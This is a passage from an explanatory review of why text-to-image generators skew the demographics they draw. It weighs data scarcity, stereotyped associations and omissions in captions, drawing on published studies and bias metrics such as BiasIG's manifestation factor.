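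Girrbach and colleagues also looked for associations without choosing the words in advance. They had an AI model describe each boxed person, and then trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break text down into recurring patterns, on the descriptions. For each group *i* and topic *t* they calculated the pointwise mutual information,

PMI(i, t) = log [P(i, t) ÷ (P(i) × P(t))]

which is zero if the topic has nothing to do with the group and positive if the two occur together more than chance would predict. These are some of the highest-scoring topics.

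| Group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black | basketball, football, assault and injury | gymnastics, poverty and hunger, beauty |
| East Asian | comics, video games, martial arts | comics, Chinese culture, school |
| Latino | bull riding, luxury cars, soccer | motorcycling, nutrition, women's rights |
| Middle Eastern | Islam, firearms, military | Islam, data protection, archaeology |
| South Asian | kabaddi, cricket, Indian religions | Indian religions, traditional music, Bollywood |
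| Southeast Asian | Buddhism, martial arts, labour | markets, fruit and vegetables, natural medicine |
| White | ice hockey, ageing, management | beauty pageants, pregnancy, flowers |

Many of these are ordinary facts of regional life, such as cricket in South Asia. Others, such as firearms for Middle Eastern men and poverty for Black women, are the kind of association the hypothesis is about. The method also produces some noise. "Volcanic eruption" scored highly for Black women for no clear reason, and the programming language Java turned up for Southeast Asian people because Java is also an island in the region. The AI model may also have added its own stereotypes. Crime words were very rare in its descriptions but twice as common for Middle Eastern people as for White people.

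The researchers take the generic topics for White people, such as ageing and pregnancy, as a sign that White people are the default in the collection. They may be right, but the pattern also partly reflects group size. A group that makes up half of all people can at most double its share in any topic, whereas a group that makes up 2% can increase its share fiftyfold. Large groups therefore tend to have weaker and blander associations, whatever the pictures show.

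### From captions to generated faces

Girrbach and colleagues tested whether generators learn these associations for gender, using words for kinds of people. Most came from a list of social roles, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", 2,261 of which appeared in at least 100 LAION-400M captions. Another 356 came from a list with more adjectives.

For each word, the researchers took the training pictures that had the word in their captions and showed only men or only women, and calculated the percentage that showed women. Then they had Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, two models from 2022, generate pictures for each word from prompts like "A picture of a sailor". They continued until they had 100 pictures that each showed exactly one person with a recognisable gender, or had made 500 attempts, and again calculated the percentage of women. They plotted each word as a point on a graph, with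 women's share of the training pictures along the bottom and their share of the generated pictures up the side, and fitted a straight line to the points.

The line has an R² of 0.64 for the first model and 0.63 for the second, which means that who appears with a word in the data accounts for nearly two thirds of the variation between words in whom the model draws. The errors for individual words are still sizeable. With an R² of 0.64, the typical error is 60% as large as the error from guessing the average for every word.

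R² measures variation *between words*. Women's overall share of the collection is the same number whether the word is "sailor" or "nurse", so it cannot account for any of that variation. The words differ in how strongly they are associated with women and in how often their captions leave out gender. But R² does not measure whether a model draws men too often overall. If it drew them ten percentage points too often for every word, the fit would be just as good. The test is therefore strong evidence that generators learn associations, but it does not show that scarcity has no effect.

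### What the line does not show about cause

Stable Diffusion's training data came from LAION-5B, not LAION-400M. Girrbach and colleagues expected the two datasets to pair words and people in similar proportions, which is plausible because both came from the same kind of web crawl. They also tested models trained on LAION-400M itself. These were versions of CLIP, which scores how well a text matches a picture. The same sort of line fitted them about as well, with an R² between 0.57 and 0.71 depending on the test pictures.

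Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *DIMCIM*, avoided the mismatch for an image generator, though they studied objects instead of people. They trained a model only on CC12M, a collection of 12 million captioned pictures. They then used one program to score attributes such as "wooden" or "ceramic" in the training pictures and in pictures the model generated from prompts that didn't specify those attributes. Across 30 kinds of object, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.85 (an R² of about 0.72). Because the same program scored both sets, its mistakes could have made them look more alike than they were. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that the fit for Stable Diffusion is due to comparing the wrong collections.

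A generator almost certainly learns from data that nurses are usually women, but it is unclear which data. The text encoder also learned from web pictures and captions, so its associations will resemble those in the generator's own training pictures. In the experiment by Kuchlous and colleagues, the encoder produced stereotypes without any contribution from the training pictures. If that happened in Stable Diffusion, the training pictures would predict the output well even where they did not cause it.

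Settling this would take an experiment that changes the training data. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes one for language models. The researchers took documents that mentioned a profession for which the model was biased, swapped the stereotypical pronouns for the opposite ones, and repeated part of the model's training on the altered text to see whether it still linked the profession to one gender. The equivalent for an image generator would be to change which groups appear in pictures captioned with a word, while keeping each group's overall share, the encoder and everything else the same. Any change in the output would then have to come from the association in the pictures.

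### The remaining third

Some of the variation that the line doesn't explain is measurement error. The classifiers make mistakes, the collection is a stand-in for the real training data, and a word can mean different things in a caption and a prompt. The fit was worse for the list with more adjectives, probably because adjectives often describe things other than people.

Girrbach and colleagues also describe the relationship as closer to an S-shaped curve than a straight line, with moderate skews in the data becoming more extreme in the output, as one would expect from amplification. But allowing for this curve raised R² by only one to three percentage points, so this simple kind of amplification explains little of the variation that a straight line leaves unexplained.

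Many words that appear mostly with women in the data still produced mostly pictures of men. This is hard to explain with a simple version of the stereotype hypothesis, in which the model copies each word's skew. Scarcity doesn't explain it any better, because the count for each word already reflects any shortage of women. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the counts include captions that name the person's gender. These captions can make the counts a poor guide to what a prompt that doesn't mention gender will produce, as Seshadri and colleagues found for engineers. Indirect associations between words may also contribute.

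Teotia and colleagues found similar exceptions among objects. Flying birds were fairly common in their training pictures, but when the prompt was only "bird", the model nearly always drew one perched. They conclude that adding more pictures may not be enough in such cases. Variety also fell when they raised guidance, a setting that makes a model follow the prompt more closely. Raising it from 2 to 7.5 lowered their variety score for the model's default pictures from 0.839 to 0.802.

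The association in the data predicted CLIP's gender bias poorly for crime words and personality traits, where the audit's results are most striking. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to the small number of words (59 and 42). Another reason may be that nearly all the crime words lean towards men in both the data and CLIP, which leaves little variation for a fitted line to explain.

### Why the test failed for race

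Girrbach and colleagues also tried the test on race, but the results were inconclusive because too few of the pictures captioned with the words showed people who are not White. A word in 100 captions was common enough for the gender test. If each of those pictures shows one person and the groups have their usual shares, about seven show a Black person, and fewer show someone from each of the other non-White groups. A handful of pictures from one news story could then determine which group the word seems to be associated with.

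This supports the scarcity hypothesis. The data contained too few of these combinations for researchers to measure an association, and a model trained on the same data has just as few examples to learn from. Scarcity may also strengthen stereotypes, because a few pictures of Latino judges or Southeast Asian managers would do little to offset the far more numerous pictures of those groups in stereotypical settings.

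For some words, however, the racial association is strong enough to see without a statistical test. Porikli and Porikli found that over 90% of the people in pictures of "terrorist" were Middle Eastern, in both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the newer Flux-1. Flux-1 otherwise drew mostly White people and seldom drew Middle Eastern people. Having too few training pictures of Middle Eastern people could not produce this result. The obvious explanation is an association in the training data, since Middle Eastern people's share also triples in captions with crime words, although nobody has traced this result to the data.

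### Whether the web exaggerates

An association in the data may just reflect who does which job. *Online images amplify gender bias* by Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) compares online pictures with employment figures, which helps show whether the pictures depict society accurately or exaggerate it.

The researchers searched Google Images for 3,495 social categories in August 2020 and took the first 100 results for each. Three people labelled the gender of each face. For the 685 occupations that the researchers could match to US census data, the pictures averaged 0.15 on a scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), while the census figure was 0.08. This means men made up about 57.5% of the people in the pictures of an average occupation and 54% of its workers. That gap is modest, and far smaller than the gap between the generated pictures of software developers and the workforce.

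Pictures were also more skewed than text, for categories associated with men and with women alike. The text score measured how close each word was to words such as "he" and "she" in a language model trained on Google News, so it is not strictly comparable with a count of faces. But an experiment with 423 people avoided this problem and gave the same result. Those who searched for pictures of occupations uploaded much more gendered material than those who searched for written descriptions.

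Search engines rank their results, so the results are not a random sample of the web and are only indirect evidence about training data. But Guilbeault and colleagues found that their findings held after they accounted for the ranking, and that pictures from Wikipedia and the film database IMDb showed the same pattern. The Google pictures came most often from personal blogs, followed by business, news and stock-photo sites, so the distortion seems to come from many people's choices about which picture to post or buy. It also affects how people are portrayed. According to Scimex's *AI picks up gender and age stereotypes found online*, a later analysis of 1.4 million online images suggests that women look younger than men across occupations and social roles.

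### Stereotypes in pictures without people

Pictures of objects can be used to look for stereotypes while largely setting aside how many people of each group are in the training data, because a shortage of women's faces cannot make a laptop pink. For *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked five generators for eight everyday objects, either with no group in the prompt or "for" one of nine groups, as in "car for women". The prompts ruled out people, and each prompt produced 20 pictures. The generators included GPT Image-1, Imagen 4 and Flux.2 Pro, which are much newer than the Stable Diffusion models in Girrbach and colleagues' test.

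An AI model then recorded attributes such as colour and shape, and a person who checked 1,040 of its labels agreed with 92.3% of them. In 26.6% of cases, all 20 pictures had the same value for an attribute. Flux made every laptop for women rose gold, and GPT made every teddy bear for Black people chocolate brown. Cars for men were mostly sedans, while those for women were compacts or hatchbacks. For "cup for women", Imagen and Flux drew menstrual cups, apparently because words that often occur together overrode the ordinary meaning of "cup".

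Shops do sell pink products for women, so someone who writes "for women" in a prompt is arguably asking for a difference. The evidence for stereotyping is the uniformity of the pictures, since real women do not all buy the same laptop. SDXL and Imagen produced more varied pictures than the other models because some of their pictures did not follow the instructions, for instance by including people or extra products. This happened in 56.4% of SDXL's pictures and 22.2% of Imagen's, which made their output look more diverse than it was.

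When the prompt named no group, the models drew objects most like those they drew for middle-aged and White people. On a scale where 0 means identical, the distance between the attributes of these default objects and those of objects drawn for a named group, averaged over the five models, was 0.222 for middle-aged people, 0.234 for White people, 0.295 for women and 0.302 for elderly people. Choi and colleagues infer that the models overrepresent middle-aged and White people in their defaults. Another possible explanation is that "for middle-aged people" adds little information to a prompt for a toaster. Choi and colleagues did not examine any training data, so their results cannot show which explanation is right.

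Asking for less stereotyped pictures had mixed results. When the researchers added "avoiding stereotypical styles" to the prompts with the worst bias, the differences between groups shrank by 30.9% on average. But only Flux's pictures became more varied within each group. GPT's and Qwen's became 9.9% and 19.3% more uniform as they converged on a new standard design.

### What to expect if stereotypes are the cause

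If the pictures teach stereotypes, a group's share of the generated pictures should rise or fall with the meaning of the prompt. Middle Eastern people should appear more often than their average for words about crime and war, and less often for words that rarely accompany them in the data. Luo and colleagues used rich and poor people to illustrate this difference from scarcity. The largest group should be stereotyped too, with White men linked to ice hockey and management, for example.

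If the pictures teach stereotypes, models from different developers should make similar mistakes when trained on similar parts of the web. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* found that emotion words caused broadly the same demographic shifts across models. Separate developers are unlikely to have introduced the same pattern by accident.

If the pictures teach stereotypes, a generator given a prompt that names a group should draw the person accurately but show the stereotype in the clothes, objects or background. For example, it might draw an Ethiopian man well but put him beside a broken-down car. If it drew the man badly and the car was new, that would suggest the data had too few pictures of Ethiopians.

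Finally, adding more data of the same kind should not remove the bias. As with the doubled group in the invented collection, more pictures of Middle Eastern people with the same mix of captions would raise their odds for both "doctor" and "terrorist", and leave their association with crime words at 3.9 times that of White people. Changing the mix so that more of the group's pictures show doctors and fewer show soldiers should reduce the bias, even with the same total number of pictures. If a developer made that change and the generated pictures kept the old skew, the training pictures could not be the main source of the stereotype.

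## The case that captions leave out what seems normal

An image generator can draw men for "an engineer" even when its training data contains many pictures of women engineers, if the women are captioned "female engineers" and the men just "engineers". The prompt then resembles the men's captions. This skew comes from what people choose to write, so it could arise even if the pictures were plentiful and showed no stereotypes.

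### Why people omit the obvious

Gordon and Van Durme described this problem in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) for programs that learn about the world from text. One such program extracted almost a million statements that a person may have eyes, but fewer than 1,600 that a person may have a spleen. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" fifteen times as often as "was on time". Gordon and Van Durme call this mismatch between how common things are and how often people write about them "reporting bias".

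Gordon and Van Durme explain this omission partly by the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, a rule of conversation under which speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Everyone knows that most people have two legs, so writers have little reason to mention "a man with two legs", but "a man with one leg" is worth mentioning. People also write about what interests them, even if it is ordinary. "Brown hair" appears only about one and a half times as often as "red hair" in web text, so red hair is mentioned far more than its share of the population would suggest.

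What people leave out also depends on what they have already said. A writer who calls someone a Canadian citizen will seldom add that the person was born in Canada, but may well mention "an Egyptian-born Canadian". Occupations create similar expectations about gender. Van Miltenburg (2016), in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, gives the examples "female surgeon" and "male nurse" from earlier research on language. Writers add the gender in these phrases because the job suggests the other one.

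Linguists call a category unmarked if it needs no label and marked if it gets one. "Lion" can mean any lion, for example, while "lioness" is only for females. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) summarises how sociologists extended the idea to people, treating whiteness and masculinity as unstated norms. The gender norm changes with the job, so leaving it out of captions should push the default for nurses towards women and the default for mechanics towards men. If White is the norm for nearly every job, leaving that out should push the default towards White people across jobs, which would look much like the effect of having too few pictures of other groups.

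### Race in captions that people wrote

Flickr30K is a collection of about 30,000 photographs, each with five descriptions by paid online workers. Van Miltenburg searched the descriptions for phrases such as "Asian baby" and "white baby", then hand-sorted all 697 pictures that had "baby" in a description. The pictures showed 504 White, 66 Asian and 36 Black babies, and the rest fitted none of these groups or contained no baby. The search had found a racial label for five of the White babies (about one in a hundred), three of the Asian babies (one in 22) and four of the Black babies (one in nine).

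These are small numbers, but *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) found the same asymmetry in Dutch and German descriptions. Writers in those languages mentioned that someone was White only to contrast them with another person in the picture. This may be because White people are the majority in the countries where the writers lived. Online workers may also feel pressure to mention something specific, because an employer may reject a description that is too general.

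The effect on a generator's defaults could still be small, because it depends on how often captions leave out the group. In van Miltenburg's counts, eight of the 180 descriptions of Black babies (4.4%) had a racial label, compared with 0.2% for White babies. Black babies were over twenty times as likely to get a label, but 95.6% of their descriptions and 99.8% of those for White babies had none. Removing the labelled descriptions therefore lowers the odds that a description is of a Black baby rather than a White one by only about 4%.

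Captions would have to label people far more often to produce an extreme default this way. Suppose 70% of the people in a collection are White. For omission alone to raise that share to the 96% that Balestri found for prompts such as "a person", captions would have to name the group for about 90% of the people who are not White, even if they never did so for White people. Web captions may well reveal a person's group more often than Flickr30K's descriptions do, since they often contain personal names and places. Still, reporting bias is unlikely to explain such a default unless scarcity or another cause also contributes.

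### What CLIP learned from web captions

CLIP, the model that scores how well a text matches a picture, provides less direct evidence about web captions. *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) compares CLIP's scores on 86,744 face photographs for "a photo of a person" and for labels that add a race, a gender or an age range. It counts a face as unmarked if the plain label scores highest.

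The plain label ranked above the race labels for 47.9% of White faces but less than 17% of faces in each other group. For East Asian, Indian and Southeast Asian faces, the figure was less than 1.5%. The difference by gender was smaller, at 26.7% for men and 15.2% for women. The plain label ranked above the age labels for 57.9% of people in their thirties but only 6.7% of those over 70.

*Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) repeated the race test on three collections of faces. The plain label beat "a photo of a white person" for 51%, 54% and 33% of White faces. In two of the collections, the plain label did significantly worse for other groups. The result holds up fairly well, although its size depends on the photographs.

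It measures more than reporting bias, however. CLIP learns to score a picture and a text highly when they occur together more often than chance would predict. The plain label will therefore score highly with White faces if most pictures with plain captions show White people. That could be because captions leave out "White" or because the collection has few pictures of anyone else. "White" is also a common word for the colour of objects, which may make it a weaker label for a person. OpenAI never released CLIP's training data, so outsiders can't check how often its captions named each group.

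### Gender in the captions of 62 occupations

For gender, the captions themselves are available. Seshadri and colleagues took 500 pictures for each of 62 occupations from LAION, the collection used to train Stable Diffusion, choosing those whose captions named the occupation. They then used versions 1.4 and 1.5 of the model to generate 500 pictures per occupation for each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of a mechanic". An automatic classifier labelled gender in both sets, and its labels matched the majority view of seven people for 98% of the 200 pictures they checked.

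On average, 59.5% of the training captions revealed the person's gender, through a word such as "woman", a pronoun or a first name. As the theory predicts, captions revealed gender more often when it was unexpected for the occupation. They revealed it for 68% of women mechanics and 30% of men mechanics. Across all the occupations, the share of captions with a female word or name tended to fall as women's share of the pictures rose (a correlation of −0.458).

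In the engineer example from the first section, women's share is 25% overall, 10% where captions do not reveal gender, and 40% where they do. Half the captions must therefore reveal gender, which gives the following counts for 100 engineers.

| | Caption reveals gender | Caption does not | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Women | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Men | 30 | 45 | 75 |

Captions leave out gender for 20% of the women and 60% of the men, so the omission ratio is one third, as in the first section.

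In the example, the generated pictures also had 10% women, but the match is less close in the paper's detailed results. Women are 20.6% of the engineers in the training pictures there, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew between 0% and 2.6% women, depending on the prompt. Version 1.5 reached 10.6% with the prompt for a face but stayed below 2% with the other three. Leaving gender out of captions therefore explains part of the shortage of women, but on most prompts the models drew even fewer women than the pictures captioned without gender would suggest.

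The results for mechanics depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Women are 17.6% of the mechanics in the training pictures, and correcting for captions that reveal gender would lower this to about 9%. Version 1.4's average over the four prompts was close to that, at 9.3%, but it drew 35.3% women for "a mechanic at work" and less than 2% for each of the other three.

### How much of the amplification omission explains

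Seshadri and colleagues define amplification as how much further the generated pictures are from an even split than the training pictures are. If women are 20% of the training pictures and 10% of the generated ones, the amplification is 10 percentage points. They measured it several times for Stable Diffusion 1.4, making the captions and prompts more alike each time.

| What they compared | Average amplification (points) |
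|---|---:|
| Prompts with all sampled captions | 12.57 |
| Prompts with captions that do not reveal gender | 8.66 |
| Prompts with the captions closest in wording | 6.76 |
| Prompts with the closest captions that do not reveal gender | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |
| Training captions that do not reveal gender, used as prompts | 2.05 |

Most of the apparent amplification disappears when the captions resemble the prompts, but gender words explain only part of that drop. Excluding captions that reveal gender removes 3.91 of the original 12.57 points, or 2.41 points when the captions are already close in wording to the prompts. By this measure, naming the unexpected gender explains between a fifth and a third of the amplification. Much of the rest comes from other differences in wording, such as a caption about a "muscular bearded" athlete, which strongly implies a gender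 without stating it.

When prompted with its training captions, the model came close to reproducing the skew in its data. When a caption revealed a gender, the generated picture matched the gender of the person in the original picture 98.41% of the time. For captions that didn't reveal gender, the model still amplified the skew slightly.

Even after both corrections, the amplification depended on the prompt. It was 1.11 points for "a photo of the face of" someone, too small to distinguish from zero, but 8.72 points for "a portrait photo of" someone. Women made up 9.4% of version 1.4's images for a portrait photo of an attorney and 65.1% for an attorney at work. Neither prompt mentions gender, so missing gender words alone can't explain the difference. Stable Diffusion's text encoder may contribute, but Seshadri and colleagues could not separate its effect from that of the captions.

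Some occupations also shift in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts. Women are 30.2% of the surgeons in the training pictures, so captions should tend to mention that they are women, and "a surgeon" should produce even fewer of them. But for two of the four prompts, 82.5% of the surgeons version 1.4 generated were women. For supervisors, the share of women fell from 65.2% in the training pictures to at most 18.3% in the generated ones. The averages above exclude cases where the majority gender changes, so they leave out some of the largest differences between the data and the output.

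### Whether a larger collection restores what people omit

Even if people seldom write something down, a much larger collection of captions might contain enough examples of it. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) tested this for counting, spatial positions, time and negation in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*. They studied models that interpret images rather than generate them, and they did not study demographic groups, so applying their results to gender or race is an analogy.

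Grice's maxims explain why captions seldom contain such information. People don't write "there are no parrots" under a picture of a dog and a cat. Someone posting a photograph from a match is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the spectators. To measure how rare this information is, Kamath and colleagues searched captions for relevant words and checked samples by hand. In the two-billion-pair version of LAION, they estimate that 1.7% of captions actually count something in the picture, 0.2% say something about time, 0.1% describe a position, and 0.1% use negation.

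They then tested 32 versions of CLIP trained on between 80 million and two billion image-caption pairs. More data and larger models did not improve how CLIP handled space or time, and helped only slightly with negation. Counting improved, but matching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computation. Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help either, which suggests that people leave out similar things in many languages.

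Changing the instructions to caption writers made much more difference. Kamath and colleagues gave people the same 100 photographs with different instructions. With the general instructions from a widely used collection, 2% of the captions used negation and 2% described time. When the instructions asked for both, the figures rose to 52% and 44%. The writers were able to describe these things, so the usual gaps in captions come from what people choose to mention.

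At least one newer model does well on some of these skills. In the same tests, OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, scored 97.6% on spatial positions and 97% on time, though only 64.7% on negation. OpenAI hasn't published o1's training data, so these scores could come from scale, from captions written to fill the gaps, or from the way o1 reasons. The evidence against scale applies only to adding more captions of the usual kind.

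The analogy with demographic groups is imperfect, because a face is visible whether or not the caption describes it. A model can learn what women engineers look like from pictures with any caption, whereas it can't learn the word "before" from captions that never use it. In both cases, though, enlarging a collection doesn't change what people habitually leave out of captions, so it normally leaves the omission ratio and the skewed default as they were.

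Colour may be a closer comparison for gender. Kamath and colleagues note that models handle colours well despite reporting bias. People write "green banana" more often than "yellow banana", but yellow looks similar on a banana and on a car, so a model can learn the colour from one object and apply it to another. Colour words are also common, and "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION's captions. Gender words are common too, and they probably combine with nouns in a similar way, since much of what makes a nurse look male also makes an engineer look male. If so, a model could draw women for "a nurse" by default and still reliably draw men for "a male nurse".

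### Captions written by machines

Developers increasingly replace web captions with machine-written ones. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) describes one way to do this for an image generator. The researchers adapted a captioning program using descriptions that people had written for the purpose, had it recaption the generator's training pictures, and trained the generator on the new captions. For the longer descriptions, they asked people to say what they saw in one or two detailed sentences, so it was up to each writer whether to mention gender or race.

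If a captioning program mentioned gender equally often for men and women, the omission ratio would be one, and women's share of "engineer" would return from 10% to 25%, their share in the pictures. There is some evidence that machine captions help with gender. *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (2023) trained one CLIP model on selected web captions and another on captions from the program BLIP2, then tested how often each correctly labelled the gender of a face.

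| Gender labelled correctly | Web captions | Machine captions |
|---|---:|---:|
| White women | 47.1% | 70.8% |
| Black women | 20.3% | 36.9% |
| White men | 88.8% | 73.7% |
| Black men | 93.0% | 87.2% |

The gap between men and women shrank considerably, and overall accuracy rose for every racial group. A likely reason is that BLIP2 wrote "a woman" for many pictures whose web captions had a product name or nothing useful. But the gap between White and Black women grew from 27 to 34 points, and some of the improvement for women came with lower accuracy for men. The test also doesn't measure which people a generator would draw.

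Captioning programs often repeat the human habit of leaving out race when it seems normal. *VisBias* (2025) found that GPT-4V, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 Vision used the word "Asian" much more in descriptions of Asian people than in those of White men, but GPT-4o did not. In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, programs named race for Black people but not for White people. LLaVA used words such as "blonde" and "blue" more for White people, probably to describe hair and eyes.

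The difference between GPT-4V and GPT-4o suggests that such marking isn't inevitable, and some descriptions avoid racial words. Girrbach and colleagues print four examples from their machine-written descriptions of people in LAION-400M. The program called two of the people women and the other two "a person". It named nobody's race, but it described one person's clothes as "traditional Middle Eastern attire". Four examples are too few to show how often this happens, but the clothing description shows that a caption can point to a group without naming it.

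Instructions matter for machines as well as for people. Kamath and colleagues examined LLaVA's training data, much of which GPT-4 wrote, and found that negation and time were still rare. GPT-4 was told to include counts and positions, and the text had more words for these, but many of the descriptions were wrong. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reporting Bias in Visual-Language Datasets*, argue that the problem affects machine-written captions as well as those from websites and paid writers.

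A captioning program can also add information that isn't in the picture, such as calling a surgeon "he" when a mask and gown hide the person. *BioPro* (2025) measures how often captioning programs mention gender in 3,410 photographs where it is unclear. Such a caption would replace an omission with a guess that probably follows the stereotype.

These results suggest that machine captions reduce reporting bias for gender more than for race. The evidence is indirect because none of these studies trained the same image generator on both kinds of caption and compared the people it drew. Results from finished generators also can't show whether bias comes from the captions or the pictures. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) gave five leading generators 3,217 prompts that didn't mention gender, and the models still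 showed women mostly in caring roles and men in technical or physical work. The training captions may have omitted gender unevenly, or the training pictures may have shown women more often in caring roles.

Detailed captions could also make short prompts even less like the training captions. If every training caption describes a person's appearance in two sentences, the model has fewer direct examples of what to generate for a prompt such as "an engineer", which doesn't specify the person's group.

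### Predictions about defaults, obedience and new captions

Reporting bias should make defaults more extreme than the training pictures, in whichever direction people expect. Nurses fit this prediction well. Women are 88.8% of the nurses in the training pictures that Seshadri and colleagues sampled, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew only women for all four prompts. Surgeons do not fit the prediction. For race, the default should lean towards the group that caption writers treat as normal, so a model trained on captions from another country may have a different default even if the pictures are the same.

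A generator should also follow the prompt well when it names the group. Captions name a group most often when it is unexpected, so they provide many examples that connect "female" with women mechanics. If the problem were instead too few pictures to learn from, the generator should follow such prompts poorly. It might even follow prompts less well when they name the group that people seldom mention. For example, "a white nurse" could produce a white uniform if captions rarely use "white" for a person.

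Adding more pictures with the same kind of captions should help less than their number suggests. Doubling the women engineers in the table would raise their share of all engineers from 25% to 40%, but their share of engineers whose captions don't reveal gender would rise only from 10% to 18%.

The clearest test would be to change the captions and leave the pictures alone. Removing every word that reveals gender should raise women's share of the pictures generated for "an engineer" from 10% to 25%, but the model then couldn't learn what "a female engineer" means. Revealing gender in half the captions of women and half the captions of men should also raise the share to 25%, while still letting the model learn that phrase. If scarcity or stereotypes in the pictures were the only cause, neither change should affect how many women the model draws for "an engineer".

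## Testing whether the skew follows the meaning of the prompt

Too few pictures, stereotypes in the pictures and omissions in the captions should each leave a different pattern in what a generator draws.

| Change | Too few pictures | Stereotypes in the pictures | Omissions in the captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unmarked prompt gets a different meaning | Each group keeps the same deficit | Groups rise and fall with the concept | The default leans towards whoever people expect |
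| The prompt names a group | Poor likeness or the wrong group, if pictures are very few | Right group, stereotyped surroundings | Right group |
| Developers add pictures with the same kind of captions | The bias shrinks | The pattern across concepts stays | The bias shrinks less than the numbers suggest |
| Developers rewrite the captions and keep the pictures | No change | No change | The default changes |

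The explanations predict different results for the top row. Changing a word in the prompt doesn't change the share ratio in the first section's equation, so if the odds change, scarcity can't be the whole cause. But comparing two words can't rule out scarcity as a partial cause, because a group's low overall share lowers its odds for both words.

### How BiasIG scores a model

Luo and colleagues built BiasIG partly to make this comparison. Its 47,040 prompts cover 179 occupations, eleven kinds of relationship between two people, and twelve pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "rich" and "poor" or "honest" and "deceitful". About nine-tenths of the prompts name a sex, a race or an age, and the rest name none of these. Eight models generated eight pictures for each prompt. An AI model then labelled the main person in each picture by sex, age band and race (White, Black, East Asian or South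 Asian). On 1,000 generated pictures, its labels matched those of a ten-person panel 100% of the time for sex, 98.6% for race and 95.2% for age.

*BIGbench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the benchmark, explains that GPT-4o added details to the prompts to fit each identity, such as the person's surroundings, expression or clothes. People screened these details for quality, but a setting that suits "a poor person" could itself suggest a particular group. A difference between "rich" and "poor" may therefore come partly from the surroundings that GPT-4o added.

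For unmarked prompts, each model gets a default score, which compares the generated shares with reference shares from population statistics. If **p** is the list of generated shares and **q** the list of reference shares, the score is

S = ½ × [(**p** · **q**) ÷ (|**p**| |**q**|) + 1]

A perfect match scores 100%. Shares can't be negative, so the score never falls below 50%. High scores are therefore easy to get, and a model that draws only men scores 85.4% even when the reference is half women. For named-group prompts, the score is the percentage of pictures that show the requested group.

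Neither score distinguishes a constant skew from one that depends on the word. For that, Luo and colleagues use a manifestation factor, η, which they calculate from pairs of favourable and unfavourable prompts. For each group, let *p* be its generated share for the favourable prompt and *q* its share for the unfavourable one, and let *p*′ and *q*′ be the reference shares. The size of the deviation is

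α = k × [(p − p′)² + (q − q′)²]

where *k* is a weight. The factor starts at 0.5 and moves by α for each group and pair:

η = 0.5 + Σ (±α)

If a group is above its reference share for both prompts, or below it for both, α counts as negative and the factor falls. BiasIG labels this pattern "ignorance" and attributes it to a shortage of training pictures. If the group is above its reference share for one prompt and below it for the other, α counts as positive and the factor rises. Luo and colleagues call this pattern "discrimination" and attribute it to associations in the data.

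| Model | Default score (%) | Named-group score (%) | Factor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SDXL | 89.32 | 92.53 | 0.625 |
| Stable Cascade | 88.91 | 87.25 | 0.652 |
| SDXL Turbo | 87.81 | 88.99 | 0.626 |
| LCM-SDXL | 86.87 | 88.90 | 0.628 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 86.64 | 87.91 | 0.640 |
| SDXL Lightning | 85.76 | 87.33 | 0.657 |
| Playground 2.5 | 84.79 | 92.28 | 0.654 |
| PixArt-Σ | 82.35 | 95.67 | 0.649 |

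All eight factors are above 0.5, and they hardly change when the researchers repeat the test. Using the same reasoning as in their example of rich and poor people, Luo and colleagues conclude that scarcity can't be the only cause of the bias. They report that the models link White people with favourable words and other groups with unfavourable ones. In the 2024 version, they also blamed "insufficient ethical oversight during data collection" and suggested that the people who collected the data had amplified bias through their own stereotypes. But a skew in a model's output can't show who caused it. The same associations could come from the people who took, chose or captioned the pictures before anyone collected them. The 2026 version leaves out the claim about data collection.

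### Why the label depends on the reference

Suppose White people make up 15% of the reference population, and a model draws them in 90% of pictures for "rich" and 60% for "poor". The skew clearly follows the meaning of the prompt, since the two shares are 30 points apart. But both shares are above 15%, so the formula counts this as ignorance. The deviation is 0.75² + 0.45², or 0.765 before weighting, which moves the result a long way towards 0.

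Now suppose the reference is 50% women, and a model draws 55% women for one word and 45% for its opposite. The formula classifies this ten-point gap as discrimination because the two shares fall on opposite sides of the reference, even though the deviation is tiny (0.005). A model with both patterns would get a factor well below 0.5 and be labeled "ignorance", even though its largest bias is a strong association between White people and wealth.

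Changing the reference population alone can also reverse the label. If White people made up 75% of it, as they might for a model meant for one country, shares of 90% and 60% would fall on opposite sides of that figure, and the same pictures would count as discrimination. For race, BiasIG uses the world population, which Luo and colleagues call a practical proxy and not a universal target.

We can compare the two prompts without a reference. At 90%, the odds of a White person are 9 to 1, and at 60% they are 1.5 to 1, so the word "rich" multiplies the odds by six. For the women, the odds differ by a factor of only about 1.5. This comparison ranks the two biases sensibly. It follows from the equation in the first section, where the share ratio cancels when we divide the odds for one word by the odds for another.

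The factor also doesn't show which group benefits. It rises by the same amount whether a model draws too many White people for "poor" and too few for "rich", or the reverse. We need the shares themselves to support the claim that White people get the favourable words. Luo and colleagues give the example of "an attractive person", for which five models drew between 79% and 100% White people. But this example covers only one of two opposite prompts, and a model that had seen few pictures of other groups would also draw mostly White people for "attractive".

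### Opposite signs in two versions of the formula

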